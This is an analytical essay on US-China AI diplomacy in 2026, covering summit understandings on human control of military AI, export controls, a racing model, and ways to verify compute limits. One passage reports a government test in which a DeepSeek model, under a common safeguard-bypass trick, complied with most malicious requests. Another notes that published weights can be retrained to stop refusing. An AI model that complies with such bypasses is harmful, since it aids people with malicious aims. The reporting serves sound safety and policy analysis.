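The two governments described the September agreement in similar terms. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes a White House fact sheet promising a dialogue on "risks and benefits", another exchange by November and a channel for incidents. Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026) lists the same three things. The White House said the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", but the term in the Chinese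 list is still AI.

Chinese officials put more emphasis on equal treatment. Foreign minister Wang Yi said the two countries should use their strengths "rather than guard against each other", according to Guangming Online's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, was more concerned with limiting the dialogue, writing that it must not "drift toward global governance".

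The accounts of the Shenzhen meeting differ much more. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's claim that the leaders had agreed on human involvement in military AI decisions. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports only that Xi called for more coordination on safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. It presents this as Xi's view rather than as an agreement, and doesn't mention military decisions or guardrails.

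The Shenzhen understanding is therefore broader than the Lima statement but weaker. Both governments published the Lima commitment, but there is no Chinese text of the Shenzhen one for American officials to cite if they accuse China of breaking it. Bessent was also unclear about what the understanding covers. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions", then spoke of major military actions. A drone that chooses its own target might comply with the second version but not the first.

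The guardrails are even vaguer. Trump told NBC that it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but that he and Xi "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Before the trip, Bessent said in a speech that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Neither Xinhua's account of the meeting nor AsiaOne's report of Bessent's interview mentions such an exchange.

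### Whether the controls destroy trust

Critics argue that the controls destroy the trust that safety cooperation needs. To cooperate, each government has to reveal things it would rather hide, such as accidents and weaknesses in its models. If Beijing thinks Washington wants to hold China back, it will suspect that safety proposals serve the same purpose.

China's first reaction to Mythos fits this argument. According to Stan, Beijing also described an AI industry proposal to slow development as fearmongering. PBS News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (2026) describes Washington and Beijing as each seeing the other as the problem.

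But new controls have not stopped the talks. China signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks in November 2023, a week after BIS published its stricter chip rule, and Xi agreed that month to the Geneva talks. In 2026 Xi met Trump three days after BIS filed the rule on rented chips, and still called for closer coordination on AI safety.

China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) connected the AI dialogue to American restrictions in October 2026. When it objected to the ban on Chinese AI products in civilian agencies and to the trade-secret sanctions, it also said it hoped the United States would "make good use" of the dialogue, Xinhua reports. MOFCOM was not complaining about chips, and the link it made was mild, because it used the dialogue as a reason for restraint and did not threaten to leave it.

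The Cold War is further evidence that rivals can cooperate on safety while restricting trade. The United States and its allies limited exports of computers and machine tools to the Soviet Union for four decades. In 1987 Congress was furious that a Toshiba subsidiary had sold the Soviets advanced milling machines in breach of those limits. That December the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty eliminating a class of nuclear missiles, with inspections on both sides.

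However, the AI talks have so far required very little of either government. A general statement about human control takes hardly any trust and is clearly compatible with the export controls. Letting foreign engineers into a data centre would take a great deal of trust, and nobody has tried it. Easing the controls might help, though Beijing and Washington would still distrust each other over Taiwan and hacking.

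### Whether an American lead gives time for caution

Some supporters of the controls defend them on safety grounds. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that a lead of one or two years over China would let American developers spend some of that time learning how their models work before they build more powerful ones. If Chinese developers are only weeks behind, an American company that pauses to fix a problem may lose its lead.

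Anthropic did something like this when it limited the release of Mythos because of the model's hacking ability. If a Chinese equivalent had already been available, limiting the release would have protected far fewer people. But the measured gap between US and Chinese models in mid-2026 was four to eight months, well short of the lead Amodei wants.

A lead can also make the other side more hostile. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model this trade-off in *Racing to the Precipice*. In a version with two developers, each chooses a level of care between 0, which makes disaster certain, and 1, which rules it out. Care slows a developer down, so the winner is whoever has the higher value of capability minus care. Call the leader's advantage in capability Δ. Hostility, e, measures how much each side minds the other winning, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as a disaster). If both know where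 they stand, the leader's care settles at

care = Δ ÷ e, up to a maximum of 1.

Suppose the lead is 0.2 and hostility is 0.4. The leader chooses a care level of 0.5, so there is an even chance of disaster. If the other developer accepts defeat, its expected payoff is 0.5 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.3. To overtake the leader, it would have to lower its own care to just under 0.3, which would give it an expected payoff of no more than 0.3, so it has no reason to rush. If the leader were any more careful, the other developer would do better by rushing.

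Now suppose chip controls raise the lead to 0.3. If hostility stays the same, the leader's care rises to 0.75. If the controls also double hostility to 0.8, care falls to 0.375, lower than before the controls. These numbers are invented, but the controls make the race safer only if they increase the lead by a larger proportion than hostility, so people who agree about the dangers of a race can still disagree about the controls.

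Real developers also face more than one rival. If Anthropic delays a model by three months, OpenAI or Google may overtake it, however far behind Chinese companies are. An American lead over China gives American companies time to be careful only if they agree to use it that way or their government makes them. Trump seems unlikely to require this. The Business Times' *'Under human control': Xi urges AI safeguards at White House summit* (2026) reports that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is", and he said in Shenzhen that he would not allow strong regulation.

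*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that a state would sabotage a rival's AI project, by hacking it or even attacking its data centres, if it feared the rival was about to control superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. The paper calls this deterrent mutual assured AI malfunction. If this is right, a long American lead could provoke an attack before anyone had used the extra time the lead provided. But sabotage only works as a deterrent if each side can tell how close the other is to superintelligence, and an attack on a data centre could start a war.

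### Whether a shortage of chips makes developers careless

The controls could also make Chinese models less safe. Testing a model for dangerous abilities and monitoring its users take computing power that a developer could use to run experiments or serve paying customers. A shortage of computing power also encourages developers to publish their models' weights so that others can run them. Developers cannot take back published weights, and users can train a model to stop refusing harmful requests.

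Some Chinese models have weak safeguards. In September 2025 the US government's testing centre, CAISI, reported that a version of DeepSeek's R1 complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around its safeguards. The American models tested for comparison complied with 8 per cent.

A shortage of chips does not explain this difference well. Post-training, the stage in which developers normally teach a model to refuse harmful requests, took less than 0.2 per cent of the chip-hours used to train DeepSeek-V3. Developers with plenty of chips can be careless too. xAI trained Grok 4 with more computing power than was used for any other known model, but released it in July 2025 and did not publish a safety report until August.

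There is also little reason to expect Chinese developers to spend extra chips on safety. When Moonshot found more efficient training methods for Kimi K3, it built a much larger model. Easing export controls would probably lead to larger models too, unless the relief came with conditions.

### What China could promise

The remaining argument for relief is that Washington could trade it for such conditions. No public account of the talks mentions an offer of this kind, and Bessent said the understanding on military AI had "nothing to do with competition". To work, a deal would need a promise specific enough to measure, a way to check it, and relief that Washington could withdraw.

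| Promise | How the other side could check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Keep humans in military decisions | Inspect weapons and their software | A software update can undo it |
| Report serious AI incidents | Compare reports with intelligence | Nobody knows how many go unreported |
| Keep training runs below a compute limit | Count chips and track their use | Better algorithms make the limit less useful |
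| Test models before release | Watch or repeat the tests | The developer can still use the model internally |
| Don't publish weights of models that fail an agreed test | Look for the weights and test them | Nobody can recall published weights |

The November understandings would be a poor thing to pay for, because Washington has little chance of finding out whether Beijing keeps them.

Training compute is easier to measure, but a limit high enough to allow the largest American training runs would not restrict Chinese developers. Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, while pre-training Kimi K3 probably took about 2 × 10²⁵. If both governments banned runs larger than Grok 4's, Chinese developers could still do runs about 25 times the size of K3's, so Beijing would give up almost nothing in return for chips. A limit of 2 × 10²⁵ would restrict China, but it would also force American developers to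 do far smaller runs than they already have.

The two governments could set different limits on computing, but Beijing has rejected a similar idea for nuclear weapons. In November Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but did not promise talks on reducing their arsenals. China has always refused three-way reductions because its arsenal is much smaller than the other two countries', according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). It would have the same reason to refuse a permanently lower limit on computing.

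The promise not to publish certain weights looks more practical. Publication is visible to everyone, and outsiders can test the model, as the British and American institutes did with K3. Chinese developers would give something up, since they have won much of their influence abroad through open models. Both governments would also benefit if criminals had fewer good hacking tools. But the governments would have to agree on a test, and American companies that publish weights would have to accept the same rule.

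Beijing might also want something other than chips. In the DigiChina forum, Paul Triolo suggests bringing China under a "protective umbrella" for defensive uses of frontier models. American companies could, for example, use Mythos to find flaws in widely used software and share the fixes with Chinese network operators. This would address the fear that Lee describes without adding to China's computing power. However, the fixes could also help Chinese hackers attack anyone who had not yet installed them.

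### How to check a limit on computing

Researchers have proposed many ways to verify compliance with rules on AI training. *Verification Methods for International AI Agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) starts with methods a government can use without the other government's permission, such as studying satellite images, electricity use and customs records. Other methods require access to data centres and chip factories, or special features in the chips.

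*Location Verification for AI Chips* (Brass and Aarne, 2024) examines one such feature, a location check that times a chip's answers to servers in known places. Singapore is about 2,600 kilometres from Hong Kong, so even at the speed of light a message takes about 17 milliseconds to go there and back. A chip that answers a server in Singapore within 5 milliseconds can't be in Hong Kong, provided nobody has copied its secret key. A slow answer doesn't show that the chip is far away, because the network may be congested.

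Location checks could show that a chip is still in an approved data centre, but not what it is being used for. Beijing would probably object to any system that Americans ran alone, given its suspicions about back doors in the H20. It might accept one that Chinese engineers had helped to design and could inspect.

Inspectors could find large data centres fairly easily. The 186,000 H200s needed to train a model like Grok 4 in 90 days would draw about 130 megawatts, not counting cooling or the rest of the servers. A site that size needs substations and cooling equipment that satellites can see. Once inside, inspectors could count the chips and compare their serial numbers with sales records.

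Inspectors would then have to find out how the operator had used the chips. *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a method in which each chip occasionally records a short digital fingerprint of the weights it is working on, and the developer keeps a full record of its training runs. Inspectors take fingerprints from a random sample of chips, ask the developer which run each belongs to, and repeat small parts of that run to see whether they get the same result.

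The sample can be surprisingly small. Suppose a country has declared 200,000 chips and secretly uses 10,000 of them, or 5 per cent, for a forbidden run. If inspectors check 60 chips at random, the chance that at least one comes from the forbidden run is

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95 per cent.

This calculation assumes that the fingerprints are reliable and that the country has declared every chip. If the 10,000 chips are in an undeclared building, the inspectors will not find them.

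Undeclared chips are a serious problem in China. The gap between Epoch AI's low and high estimates of the computing power smuggled into China by the end of 2025 is large enough for seven Grok-sized training runs at once. The exact number of chips Huawei has produced is also unknown. Export controls have made the problem worse by giving owners of smuggled chips good reason to hide them. The US government could offer to legalise smuggled chips that their owners declare and open to inspection, but this would reward people who broke its rules.

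Simple accounting is much less precise than fingerprints. Inspectors could estimate how much computing a site can do and subtract the work its operator has declared. But if they misjudged the utilisation of 200,000 H200s by five percentage points, the error over 90 days would be 7.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, enough to pre-train DeepSeek-V4-Pro almost eight times. Inspectors could therefore use accounting to detect a huge undeclared training run, but not one of the size that Chinese developers usually do.

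In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Baker, Kulp and colleagues conclude that governments could eventually combine six largely independent checks, using security features in chips, separate monitoring devices, and people such as whistleblowers. But they warn that engineers have yet to build or thoroughly test much of the technology. A government that signed a deal now would have to rely mainly on satellites, spies and visits.

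### Why delivered chips are poor collateral

In a deal on AI safety, the United States would need something it could take back if China broke its promise. The United States can refuse to repair or update chips that are already in China, but it can't repossess them.

If the United States shipped 100,000 H200s to China in return for a limit on training, and found out after 90 days that a Chinese developer had ignored the limit, the chips could already have done 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a little over half the compute used to train Grok 4. China would also still have all the chips.

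| Relief | What China keeps if Washington ends it |
|---|---|
| H200s delivered at once | All the chips |
| H200s delivered monthly | The chips delivered so far |
| Foreign HBM for Huawei | Every chip Huawei has finished with it |
| Chipmaking machines | The machines, though without foreign servicing |
| Chips rented abroad | Models it has already trained |

Beijing has more reason to comply if Washington supplies chips continuously than if it delivers them all at once. Suppose the relief is worth 10 a month to Beijing, keeping its promise reduces that benefit by 6, and Washington takes two months to notice a breach. Beijing gains 4 a month by complying, or 10 a month for two months and then nothing by cheating. Cheating therefore yields 20, the same as five months of compliance, so Beijing should comply as long as it expects the deal to last longer than that. If detection takes six months,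 the deal has to last more than fifteen months. If Washington delivers all the chips on the first day, it has nothing left to withhold, and Beijing is better off by 6 a month if it cheats, however quickly Washington notices.

Chips already delivered to China would give Washington more leverage if they had a built-in licence that expired. In *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (2024), Kulp, Gonzales and colleagues describe chips that stop working after a set amount of use unless they receive a new code. Washington could withhold the next code if China broke the agreement. But this would require new hardware, and Beijing would be asking its companies to rely on chips that a foreign government could turn off.

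Chips that Chinese developers rent abroad are the best collateral available today for commitments on AI safety. From 17 February 2027, large data centres serving Chinese customers will need licences from BIS, which could make them conditional on such commitments. A Chinese developer that wanted to rent 50,000 chips in Malaysia, for instance, might have to let inspectors check its training records there. Neither government would have to admit foreigners to a data centre at home, and BIS could decline to renew the licence if the developer broke its commitments.

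This arrangement would reveal only what the developer did in Malaysia. The developer could train a forbidden model on Huawei chips in Inner Mongolia and use the Malaysian site for everything else. Chinese companies would also worry that inspectors might steal their methods. Beijing would have to trust Washington to keep renewing the licences if China complied, which is hard after the reversals over the H20 and H200.

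### Using the supply of chips to enforce an agreement

*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes using export controls for non-proliferation. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want governments to track advanced chips much as they track the material for nuclear weapons, by recording every sale and building location checks into the chips. Their main aim is to keep terrorists and rogue states from building dangerous AI. Washington and Beijing both have reason to want this, so neither would have to offer the other concessions in return for cooperation.

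China would have to control its own exports too. If Huawei sold Ascend chips to any buyer that Nvidia refused, the system would fail. Beijing could adapt the licensing system it already has for rare earths. Huawei can't yet meet demand at home, so it would lose few sales under the rule for now.

It would be much harder to use the supply of chips to enforce limits on China itself. Huawei's expected output for 2026 is enough for about four Grok-sized training runs, and Washington can't cut off that supply. The threat of losing American chips will also weaken as Chinese factories obtain more memory.

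China has no similar hold over American developers, who don't use its chips. It could cut off rare earths, but that would hurt carmakers and arms manufacturers as much as AI companies. China would therefore want some other way to check that the Americans were keeping to the same limits, most likely by inspecting American data centres. Kratsios has said that the United States rejects any "globalist scheme of control" over AI, so the present administration would almost certainly refuse inspections.
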